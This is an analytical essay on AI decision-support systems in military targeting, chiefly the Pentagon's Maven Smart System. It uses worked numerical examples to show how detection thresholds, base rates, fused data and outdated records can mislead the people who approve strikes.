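# Automated military decision support and unexamined reliance on machine-interpreted battlefield pictures

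## How software builds a battlefield picture and where people approve it

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that interprets data and offers assessments or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems because they collect more satellite images, drone video, radar returns and intercepted signals than their staff can look through. The user usually works from a machine-interpreted picture, a display of the battlefield in which software has already detected, labelled, merged or ranked what appears. Some systems also produce target nominations, which are proposals to consider a person, vehicle or place for attack. These include the US military's Maven Smart System and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which became known during the war in Gaza.

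*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support to the 1970s, when developers wrote the rules by hand as large decision trees. Developers have since shifted towards machine learning, in which a model learns from examples the patterns that distinguish, say, a tank from a tractor. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews mostly American products and proposals and sorts their tasks into situational awareness (mapping forces, spotting anomalies), planning and execution (choosing artillery targets, pairing them with weapons) and prediction (forecasting unrest or the outcome of a battle). Vendors often advertise one product for all three kinds of task.

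An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself once someone has activated it. Wood and colleagues treat such weapons separately from AI-DSS because a criticism of one kind of system does not always apply to another. Probasco and colleagues also set aside physical control, such as the terminal guidance of a missile or the steering of a drone swarm, and keep the term "decision support" for cases in which a human uses an AI system to make a decision. The distinction is clear in principle, but its practical value depends on what the human does. A person who acts on a system's output without checking the assumptions or data behind it (unexamined reliance) leaves most of the decision to the software, even though the system still counts as decision support.

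### Maven from 2017 to 2026

Maven began in 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work signed a memo that created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. The team first sought software that could detect, tag and track objects in images and video from aircraft and satellites, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Google, the original technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analytics company, later built the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines the detection software with maps, intelligence and the paperwork for a strike. Journalists usually mean this platform when they write "Maven", but the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, runs a separate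 program under the same name.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much to shape the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to one of the exercises. Participants practised the targeting cycle, which consists of finding a possible target, identifying it, approving it, striking it and assessing the result. They moved from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software every 90 days in response to soldiers' feedback, and at least 21 companies took part.

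In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract for Maven worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every US combatant command was using the system by March 2026. In a memo on 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives a system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. The memo also moved oversight from the imagery agency to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Eight days before the deadline, Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) still described the program-of-record change as an instruction, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

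Harper also reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States had begun Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Emelia Probasco, who wrote the study of the 18th Airborne Corps, told DefenseScoop in the spring that formal training did not yet exist, because the armed services do not seriously take on training and maintenance until a system becomes a program of record. Some classes were running, but many of the people who now read Maven's display started before the military had settled how to teach it.

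A former senior defence official raised a different concern with the same outlet. The official sees sharing information and command and control as fundamentally different roles for a platform, and said permanent status could in theory move Maven from the first to the second. The military might then do its targeting directly from the system, whereas now the system proposes targets and people review them.

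### One object, from sensor to approval

Maven's internal processing is only partly public. Probasco left the details out of her study because the military was using the system in operations. The general technique is well known, however, and an imaginary truck parked beside a warehouse can illustrate it.

A drone camera records the truck from one angle, at one moment and at a certain resolution. The recording keeps pixels, a time and a position, but omits whatever the roof hides, what happened before the drone arrived and everything outside the frame. Maven draws on satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and written intelligence reports, according to a Reuters story published by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Palantir's demonstrations cite more than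 150 data sources. Additional sources fill some of the gaps in any one recording, but they also have gaps.

The next step is detection, in which a vision model scans the image for regions that resemble objects in its training data and gives each region a score. The software draws a box around every region that scores above a threshold and passes on only those boxes, perhaps with their scores. With Maven, analysts review the images the software has highlighted, and Probasco counts this among the main savings in labour. The same practice creates a risk, because an analyst who looks only at highlighted images has no chance to notice an object that the model missed in the others.

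The software must also classify the object in the box. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "military truck", 0.3 to "civilian truck" and 0.1 to everything else on its list. A display that shows only the most probable label hides the 0.3 probability that the truck is civilian. If the object is of a kind that isn't on the developers' list, the model will label it as something else. The label also leaves out the base rate, the share of all observed objects that really are of the kind sought. Where nearly every truck is civilian, even a good model will produce many false "military" labels. Nor does the label show whether the model was trained on similar scenes. Probasco and colleagues use the example of software that finds flooded buildings from the air. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Engineers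 call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those in which it is used.

Sensor fusion then combines data from several sources into one estimate. Suppose a radar followed a vehicle to the warehouse an hour earlier, and a telephone that analysts associate with an armed group connected to a nearby mast. Before combining these traces with the drone image, the software has to determine whether all three belong to the same truck. If it joins them, the result is one object with one position, one identity and quite possibly a higher confidence than any single source would support. The picture then omits the rival explanation, that the telephone belonged to someone walking past. It also omits any disagreement between the sources, unless the designers chose to preserve it.

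The software can now use the truck's position to look up a stored intelligence record. If a database lists the warehouse as a military depot, the truck is shown at a military depot, which gives it a significance that no sensor observed. The record's description is easily passed on to later steps, but its provenance (where the information came from, when, and how it was changed) may not be. An analyst might have written the entry last week or ten years ago. The age of such entries drew wide attention after a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. When an old record appears beside a current image, the whole display can look current.

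The software ranks objects in a queue. It might weigh a target's military value, its distance from available weapons and the likelihood that it will move. The queue shows the order but mostly leaves out the weights behind it and the candidates below the cutoff. Maven also has a function called "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" that suggests which weapons platforms and munitions to assign to each target.

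According to Tom's Hardware, yellow outlines on the screen mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The outlines are meant to be easy to read at a glance, but they look the same around a near-certain object and a doubtful one unless the display also shows confidence. Maven restricts data and adapts its interface to each user's role and security clearance, so an analyst and a commander discussing the same truck may see different evidence. Probasco presents this feature as a strength, and it clearly is one for work with allies.

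Finally the nomination reaches a person, who decides whether to approve it. In the version of Maven that Probasco studied, a request to strike moves digitally up the chain of command, then to the unit that fires, and afterwards to analysts who examine the damage. A log of the approver's decision may include a name and a time, but the system records what the approver looked at, and for how long, only if its designers built it to do so.

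### Speed and staffing

Accounts of Maven often repeat two figures, 1,000 recommendations an hour and 20 people matching the output of 2,000. Both appear in Probasco's 2024 study, but with a more limited meaning than in later accounts.

In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the US invasion of Iraq. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the cell had more than 2,000. The comparison measures efficiency and doesn't show how many target nominations would have been wrong in a real campaign, where the enemy hides and civilians move about.

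Probasco writes that Army leaders wanted firing units to be able to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Two years later, Tom's Hardware, relying on The Register, reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the head of the imagery agency, had said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The first figure is a goal for human decisions, the second is a claimed capacity for machine output, and neither is a measured rate of review. To keep pace with 1,000 recommendations an hour, people would have to review one every 3.6 seconds. Twenty people who divided the work evenly and did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each.

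Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a more dramatic comparison on American television in October 2026. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports him saying that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That is about 14 seconds per strike. The claim comes from the vendor, and Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. Planning is also different from vetting. Some of the targets may have come from files that analysts had compiled and reviewed over years, so the four hours would cover only the last part of the work. The quality of the result would then depend heavily on how well those files had been kept up to date.

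Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that during the war Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, puts the number struck in the first 24 hours above 1,000. "Helped" could cover anything from nominating a target to plotting it on a map, so readers can learn the scale of the military's use of Maven from these totals, but very little about the system's share in each decision.

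### Language models inside the system

Until recently, Maven's AI consisted mainly of vision models. By early 2026 it also included large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and summarise and draft documents. The best known of these was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude had until shortly before been the only AI model authorised for classified settings.

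Accounts of what Claude did there vary in detail and sourcing. Daily Tribune's *War, accelerated* makes the mildest claim, that Claude helped power an interface through which operators could ask questions in ordinary language. The BBC's anonymous sources went further, according to a Polish summary of their account, TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*. They said that analysts reviewed satellite images and drone footage in Maven, and that the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. The strongest claim, which Military Times makes without attribution, is that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance "semi-autonomously" and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Scientific American, however, reported that the Defense Department was not using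 Claude as an agent that carries out long tasks on its own, which is how its makers now advertise such models.

The one-page reports deserve as much attention as the ranking. A language model condenses images, intercepts and records into a page of prose that a commander can read and approve without opening any of them, whereas a vision model adds a box to an image that the analyst can still inspect. Summarizing is another step that loses information, and a reader cannot tell from fluent prose what was left out.

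The military stopped using Claude in the system after a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used in autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon refused any limits beyond those required by law. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to remove the company's products. Some parts of the military acted quickly. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) reported that a Marine Corps colonel had confirmed in March that his service would not use Claude in Maven. But the department as a whole missed the deadline, and in September *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a new target. The BBC's sources said staff were still using Claude for intelligence work in early October,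 shortly before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped. Sankar named models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements.

*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar also said the change had no operational impact. That may well be true in the sense that nothing stopped working. But the new models may make different mistakes from the old one, such as omitting different things when summarising the same file, so users would need to retest whatever they had learned about Claude's weak points.

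### The case for decision support

The argument for these systems begins with the manual work they replace. Probasco writes that without Maven, Army units that coordinate artillery and air strikes had no easy access to satellite data, and staff collected information, sought permission and matched munitions to targets by hand. Each step was slow and gave someone a chance to copy a coordinate wrongly or work from an old message. Human analysts also tire, and they too leave out most of what the sensors collect, because they never get to it. A fair comparison is therefore between the machine-interpreted picture and a human one that is partial and hurried.

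Speed helps in defense as well as attack. A mobile launcher may fire and leave within minutes, and soldiers under attack cannot wait hours for an answer. Stanley said at a Palantir event in March 2026 that a targeting process he had just demonstrated on Maven used to take hours. A shared map that shows friendly units may also help forces avoid firing on their own side.

Software could plausibly also help protect civilians. It can compare every nomination with a list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites, which a tired officer might forget to consult. A second sensor may contradict a mistaken identification, and time saved on clerical work could go into a closer look at the target. These benefits depend on people keeping the list current and noticing when sensors disagree, and on commanders spending the saved time on review rather than on more targets. The staffing comparison from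 Scarlet Dragon supports the claim about efficiency, but it does not show that commanders spent the saved time on review. Wood and colleagues record the opposite concern, that AI-DSS may lead to more civilian harm than would otherwise occur.

The strength of the case also varies with the task. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a tool that works out from an image which areas a sniper at a given point could see, a narrow task whose answer a tester can check. Forecasting what an enemy will do is harder. They argue that part of the uncertainty in war is like that of a coin toss, where no amount of data on past tosses reveals how the next one will land. They also cite research which found that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated. When an AI-DSS combines both sorts of task on one screen, users may extend their justified confidence in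 the first to the second.

### What an approval can mean

According to a Reuters report published by Newsmax, Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. This claim is about who is responsible for a strike, but how well people select and approve targets is an empirical question with its own terminology.

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong automated advice, as when an officer approves a strike on the truck because it is labelled "military", although the video shows a family loading furniture. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when nobody notices a launcher that fell below the detection threshold. Algorithm aversion is the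 opposite tendency, to reject automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. An officer who distrusts every label may dismiss a correct warning that the building is a clinic. A policy of only telling people to be more sceptical could thus replace one set of errors with another.

The aim is calibrated reliance, which means trusting a system as much as its accuracy in the current conditions justifies. This is hard because accuracy changes with the conditions. Maven, for instance, is markedly worse at recognising objects in bad weather. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed such a decline when the weather changed and had worked with the developers to correct it. This was calibrated reliance, but in an unusually favourable setting, with engineers close at hand. Probasco and colleagues caution that operators can sometimes, but not always, see when a system's performance is slipping.

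The rate at which people approve nominations is a poor guide to whether their review catches errors. Two officers might each review the same 100 nominations, ten of them wrong, and reject ten. The first examines the evidence and rejects the ten wrong ones. The second rejects ten at random and on average catches one wrong nomination, leaving nine among the 90 approved, the same 10 percent error rate as before the review. On paper, both officers exercised human control and rejected a tenth of the machine's nominations. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know which nominations were wrong, and in war people often learn this late or never.

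The first officer can do better than chance only with information that separates good nominations from bad ones. Sometimes the original video is enough, but if the error is in a stored record, studying a display built on that record more closely will not reveal it. The officer then needs an independent check, a review that uses information the system's output did not depend on, such as a fresh drone pass or a call to someone who knows the neighbourhood. Combining systems may make such checks harder to find. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). One display is easier to learn than ten, but an analyst who once noticed that two systems disagreed about a building may now have only one to consult.

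## How a machine-built picture hides assumptions, worked through with numbers

How much an independent check can add depends on how much the display leaves out. An example with invented round numbers gives a sense of the scale. Drones photograph 10,000 vehicles in one region, of which 100 are missile launchers and 9,900 are other vehicles such as trucks, buses and cranes. A detector finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles.

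The detector flags 90 launchers (90 percent of 100) and 495 other vehicles (5 percent of 9,900), so only about 15 percent of the 585 flags on an officer's map are right. The officer might easily have guessed 90 percent, since that is how often the detector flags a launcher. But the officer needs to know how often a flagged vehicle is a launcher, which depends on the base rate of launchers, here 1 percent.

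Odds make the calculation easier to extend. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so before the detector runs, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. The detector flags launchers 18 times as often as other vehicles (0.90 divided by 0.05), a number that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio:

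1/99 × 18 = 18/99 = 2/11

Odds of 2 to 11 correspond to a probability of 2/13, or 15.4 percent. The flag is useful evidence, since it raises the probability from 1 percent to 15, but it is still much more likely to be wrong than right.

### What a flag takes for granted

The 15 percent figure holds only for one base rate, one detection threshold and one kind of terrain. The table shows the effect of changing one of these at a time for the same 10,000 vehicles.

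| What changes | Correct flags | False alarms | Launchers missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| Only 10 launchers in the region | 9 | 500 | 1 | 2% |
| 1,000 launchers in the region | 900 | 450 | 100 | 67% |
| Stricter threshold (finds 70%, wrongly flags 1%) | 70 | 99 | 30 | 41% |
| Unfamiliar terrain (finds 70%, wrongly flags 10%) | 70 | 990 | 30 | 7% |

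An officer would see the same kind of flag in all five cases. To turn the flag into a probability, someone has to assume a base rate, and the true rate is often unknown because the enemy hides its launchers. Developers may also carry over a base rate from their test images without meaning to. If half of those images show launchers, 95 percent of the same detector's flags will be correct in the test, and a buyer who reads that figure may expect the same in the field.

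Choosing the threshold is a value judgment as well as a technical one. In the table, the stricter setting removes 396 false alarms but misses 20 more launchers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how the harm from an undetected launcher compares with the harm from an attack on a bus. Commanders would normally expect to make that judgment themselves, but an engineer may have made it months earlier by choosing a number in a configuration file.

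The last row shows the effect of distribution shift. During training, a model learns whatever features separate launchers from other vehicles in its training images. Suppose that launchers in those images were long and had dark canvas covers, while ordinary trucks were short and open. In a new region where farmers cover long trailers with dark canvas, the model will still respond to length and canvas, but those features are now much weaker evidence that a vehicle is a launcher. The likelihood ratio drops from 18 to 7. The model's score may not drop, because the features it responds to are still present and clear.

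This problem is familiar outside the military. Probasco and colleagues recall that models which had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also warn against using software tuned to one dialect of Arabic to judge the mood of social movements across the Middle East. In war, an opponent also changes the scene on purpose and tries hardest to conceal the rare equipment that matters most, so developers may have few examples to test on. If they tested the detector on 20 launchers and it found 18, they could truthfully report a 90 percent detection rate, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 68 to 99 percent.

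The effect of the fixed list of labels is harder to show in a table. Suppose the developers listed launchers, trucks, buses and cars, but the region also contains 200 mobile cranes and drilling rigs, which are long vehicles with a boom on top. The model's probabilities must add up to 100 percent across the listed kinds, so it has to treat a crane as one of the four. If the detector flags 150 of the cranes and rigs as launchers, they make up almost a third of the false alarms. A sharper photograph will not help much, because "crane" is still not one of the possible answers. Someone who knows that a building firm has its yard at that location could correct the mistake at once, but the display gives its users no reason to ask that person.

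### One image counted twice

Now suppose that an analyst looks at the drone image of one flagged vehicle and files a written report of a probable launcher at that position. The report enters a database. The fusion software finds it there, treats it as a second source with the same reliability as the first, and multiplies the odds again:

2/11 × 18 = 36/11

The displayed probability is now 36/47, or about 77 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the vehicle. If this happened with all 585 flags, an officer who trusted the display would expect about 448 launchers among them, but there would still be 90.

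The same 77 percent would be correct if the second report came from a separate sensor with the same error rates as the detector but independent errors. That sensor would confirm 81 of the 90 launchers and only about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so 81 of the roughly 106 confirmed vehicles, or 77 percent, would be launchers. The higher figure would be justified because the sensor would rule out about 470 of the detector's false alarms, while the analyst's report rules out none.

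Most real cases probably lie between these two. A radar works differently from a camera, but a long metal boom might mislead both. If the radar confirms 95 percent of the correctly flagged launchers and half of the false alarms, its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 and raises the probability from 15 percent to 26. To calculate this probability correctly, the designers need to know how often the two sensors fail on the same objects, which they cannot learn by testing each sensor alone.

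Engineers who build tracking networks call the problem data incest. In an example from *Avoiding Data Incest*, part of the documentation for the Stone Soup tracking software library, a sensor sends its data to a fusion centre and also to a second centre, which combines the data with those of another sensor and passes the result to the first. The first centre receives the same measurement by two routes, so its result leans towards that one sensor and has an unrealistically small uncertainty. *State Estimation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two systems pass a single estimate back and forth, each time combining it with their own as if it were new. Their stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero, although their only data was the original estimate. The text compares this to the way a rumour becomes "true" in society.

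Data streams can be correlated without sharing a measurement. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that this may happen because they use the same map or the same prior assumption. A military equivalent would be two otherwise separate systems that look up the same intelligence record.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) explains one remedy with two estimates of the same quantity, each with a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely an estimate may stray). If the estimates are independent, combining them halves the variance to 1/2. If one is a copy of the other, the variance should remain 1. A method called covariance intersection is designed for cases where nobody knows which is true. It takes a weighted average of the inverse variances instead of summing them. Here any choice of weights gives a variance of 1, so combining the estimates yields no gain in precision.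 The drawback is that it yields no gain even when the estimates are independent. Another remedy, in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, is for each system to pass on only what its latest measurement added, instead of its whole accumulated estimate.

These methods work well for numerical estimates such as position or speed. A sentence in an intelligence summary has no variance, and software can discount it properly only if someone recorded which image the writer looked at. Public accounts of Maven do not describe how it handles reports with a common origin, so the 77 percent figure illustrates a possible failure but cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

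Fusion has benefits despite the assumptions it can hide. Newman and Mitzel (2024), writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, explain that combining independent observations brings a statistical gain, that sensors in different places can fix a position better than one sensor can, and that different types of sensor can make up for each other's weaknesses. Bath, in *Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking*, says the basic choices in a naval air-defence network include how to match observations to objects and which data the ships and aircraft should send each other.

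### Old records, single scores and missing objects

A stored record usually affects the result through the base rate. Suppose a database lists a compound as a missile depot, and one vehicle in ten at such depots is a launcher. According to the table, a vehicle flagged as a launcher there has a 67 percent chance of being one. If the army left years ago and a haulage company now rents the compound, the chance is 15 percent at best. The image may be only a minute old, but most of the apparent certainty comes from the record. If a tenth of listed sites changed use each year and nobody updated the entries, only 35 percent would still be correct after ten years. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* that outdated data can feed directly into decisions to use force, even where a person remains formally in control.

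A single score, or a colour that stands for one, conceals these differences. One vehicle may score 77 percent because two independent sensors agree, another because the software counted one image twice, and a third because it stands in a former depot. An officer would want to respond differently to each. The score may also have a wide margin of error. If nobody knows whether launchers make up 0.5 or 2 percent of the vehicles, the probability behind an ordinary flag could be anywhere from 8 to 27 percent. A display that shows "15%" gives the middle of that range but omits the range itself, and an orange outline gives even less information.

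Wording can reveal some of these hidden assumptions. Probasco and colleagues compare two messages about unrest. The first gives a 90 percent chance of an uprising. The second reports that in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators, observers recorded unrest within a certain number of weeks. Both use the same number, but the second prompts the reader to ask how many past cases there were and whether the present one resembles them.

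Sometimes the evidence behind the score is not available at headquarters. In *Multi-Intelligence Sensor Fusion*, MAG Aerospace, a defence contractor, explains that a tactical network would collapse if every aircraft sent its full video at once. Its solution is to process the images on board and send a few kilobytes with the target's location, classification and confidence score. This is a sensible way to save scarce bandwidth, but an approver who wants to see the original images may have to wait for them or do without.

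In the example, the system also misses ten launchers among the 9,415 vehicles it doesn't flag. An officer can't find them by studying the 585 flags, however carefully. A spot check probably wouldn't find any either, since a random sample of 500 unflagged vehicles would contain about half a launcher on average. The true number of missed launchers is probably higher than ten, because the count leaves out any that were under a roof when the drones flew over.

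### From a wrong nomination to a wrong approval

Analysts discard many flags before anyone proposes an attack. Suppose that after this sifting 1,000 nominations reach the people who approve them, and that 100 of the nominations are wrong. A wrong approval requires the machine to err and the reviewer then to accept the result:

P(wrong approval) = P(machine errs) × P(reviewer accepts, given that the machine erred)

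A reviewer with independent information might catch 80 percent of the wrong nominations, so the chance of a wrong approval would be 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percent, which leaves 20 errors among the 1,000. A reviewer who sees only the machine's own picture might catch 10 percent, so the chance would be 0.10 × 0.90, or 9 percent, which leaves 90 errors. These catch rates are also invented, and real ones would have to come from experiments on how often people follow wrong advice.

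Calculating how many errors get past review requires the reviewer's error rate on the cases the machine got wrong. If the machine and the reviewer are each wrong in 10 percent of cases, both will be wrong in 1 percent, or ten in every thousand, only if their mistakes are unrelated. But a crane that the detector mistakes for a launcher may also look like one to a person viewing the same image, especially when the image is already labeled "launcher".

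A reviewer's overall accuracy is misleading for a similar reason. If the reviewer who sees only the display accepts all 900 correct nominations and catches ten of the 100 wrong ones, 91 percent of the decisions are right, but approving everything unread would score 90 percent. Extra reviewers may add just as little. If three officers in succession look at the same display and notice the same ten errors, 90 wrong nominations are still approved.

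Independent checks can also introduce errors. If new information misleads the reviewer into rejecting 5 percent of the correct nominations, the unit loses 45 valid targets in order to stop 80 wrong ones. A commander whose soldiers are under fire from those valid targets may not accept that tradeoff.

The larger problem with independent checks is the time they take. At the 1,000 nominations an hour that officials have claimed for Maven, 20 reviewers have only 72 seconds for each. If an independent check takes ten minutes, they can complete 120 in an hour. If they pick nominations at random, about 12 of the 120 will be wrong, and they will catch nine or ten of those. The other 880 contain 88 errors, and the headquarters approves them unchecked. In total it approves about 90 wrong nominations, no fewer than if everyone had spent the hour glancing at the display. Checking all 1,000 within the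 hour would take 167 reviewers.

This calculation counts nominations, not strikes. Commanders reject many nominations and postpone others, and they may lack the aircraft or munitions for the rest. In practice, analysts, lawyers and several levels of command may also share the work, a planned target can get days of attention, and nominations need not arrive at the peak rate hour after hour. Still, the arithmetic shows that access to independent information is not enough if nominations arrive too fast to leave time to use it.

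### The monitor's task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the reviewer's predicament long before machine learning, in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits where a computer controls the process and a person watches in case something goes wrong. Companies install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer decides faster, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria than a person can, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task", since it is unclear why the operator's judgment should settle the matter if the company bought the computer because human judgment was inadequate.

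She also describes what an operator loses by no longer doing the work. People who controlled a plant by hand arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They kept in mind their own predictions and decisions about it, which took time to build up. Someone who only monitors has much less information for a quick decision. An approver who opens a nomination with 72 seconds to decide is in a similar position, unless they have been following the area for some time.

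Bainbridge warns that an interface ideal for normal conditions may camouflage abnormal ones as they develop, and that a controller that keeps correcting for a fault can hide it until it is out of hand. Automatic systems should therefore fail obviously. The invented detector does not do so in unfamiliar terrain, because the extra flags it produces look just like the old ones. Bainbridge adds that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. An army that buys software for its speed would then have to give up some of that speed.

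Her paper is an argument supported by studies of industrial operators and pilots, and it contains no data on targeting. Targeting is probably harder in one respect, because the operators she discusses often saw the results of their actions within seconds under manual control and could correct their own errors, whereas a targeting officer may never learn what was in the truck. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to her argument three decades later in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist.

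Which part of the work the machine does also matters. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the launcher example, software that points the cameras automates acquisition. Detection and fusion automate analysis, and ranking targets and pairing them with weapons automate much of the selection. Only the last stage, firing, is still fully manual.

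Seen this way, a system can be highly automated even if a person gives every order to fire. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly write that AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) structure the decision space before the human enters it. In their view, policymakers have given these systems little attention because they wrongly assume that software preserves human judgment if it does not use force itself.

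The four stages are a tool for designers and may be a poor description of what people do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic, Kaber, that such models may not capture how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what observers find. A real analyst moves back and forth between stages, doubts a classification because the proposed target seems odd, and calls a colleague. The scheme is most useful for finding the stage at which an assumption enters. The label list and the threshold belong to the analysis stage, and requiring human approval at the last stage does not change them.

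### How hard the advice is to check

Bainbridge's operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning, but people can sometimes check an answer without following the reasoning behind it. Fok and Weld (2023) build a theory on this difference in *In Search of Verifiability*, using a maze as their example. If an AI system claims that a route to the exit exists, a person can confirm this only by solving the maze. If the system also draws the route, the person can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall, without knowing how the system found it. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes such checking easier.

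To test the idea against earlier research, Fok and Weld compiled a table of 29 experimental tasks in which people received AI advice with explanations. In five tasks, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the human and machine together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the explanation mostly listed or highlighted what had influenced the machine, and there was no such gain. In the remaining three, the team did better, but it also did so with only the advice and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and they could see the results when they did so. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) focuses on effort, examining when people take the trouble to use an explanation to verify a prediction.

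Some targeting claims are easy to check. If the software marks a launch tube in a sharp image, an analyst can look and see whether it is there, though failing to see one in a poor image does not show that the vehicle is harmless. Rankings are harder to check. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the system recommends the nearest exit and draws only the route to it. The route may be valid, but nobody can tell that it is the shortest without seeing the other two. An officer who receives "the most important target" without the alternatives has the same difficulty. Claims about what a person intends or which group he belongs to are the hardest to check, because there may be nothing in any image that would settle them.

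An AI system's explanation can do harm when it gives a credible reason for a wrong conclusion, because the reason makes the conclusion more persuasive. Probasco and colleagues note that language models sometimes invent justifications that fit the user's expectations, and they cite research in which such explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when these came with source citations or when the explanation contradicted itself. Citations may therefore be a better safeguard than explanations alone, since they give the reader a source to check.

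One possible remedy for the problem of fusion is to show what each source indicated. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI system gave advice based on both photographs and technical data. Some participants saw only this combined advice, while others also saw what the system concluded from the photographs alone and from the data alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the separate conclusions agreed.

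Participants who saw the separate conclusions followed correct advice more often (74.7 percent instead of 69.8), but they also overruled wrong advice less often (35.8 percent instead of 41.9). They took agreement as proof, and seeing the conclusions differ did not change their decisions. The participants were not experts, the stakes were low, and agreement was uninformative by design, whereas agreement between independent military sensors would normally be informative. But the result suggests that on a display that counts one image twice, two matching source labels beside the 77 percent could make the error more convincing.

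The experiment also offers some support for deferring to the machine. In all four versions of the display, participants decided correctly in only 62 to 67 percent of cases, and they would have done better to accept every piece of advice. When they overruled the system, they were wrong more than twice as often as they were right. Fok and Weld would judge such choices by whether the person's strategy is to rely on whichever party is more likely to be correct, given what is known at the time. By that standard, a person needs a reason to overrule a system that is usually right, and also needs one to approve a launcher flag on its own, since such a flag is wrong 85 percent of the time.

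### Human-made pictures hide assumptions too

Every assumption in the launcher example has a counterpart in a headquarters without AI. An officer who draws a red symbol on a paper map also chooses from a fixed list of symbols, decides how much evidence is enough and leaves out whatever nobody reported. The symbol doesn't show how old the report behind it is. The officer can mistake two sergeants who heard the same rumour for two independent sources, and few people work out a base rate in their heads.

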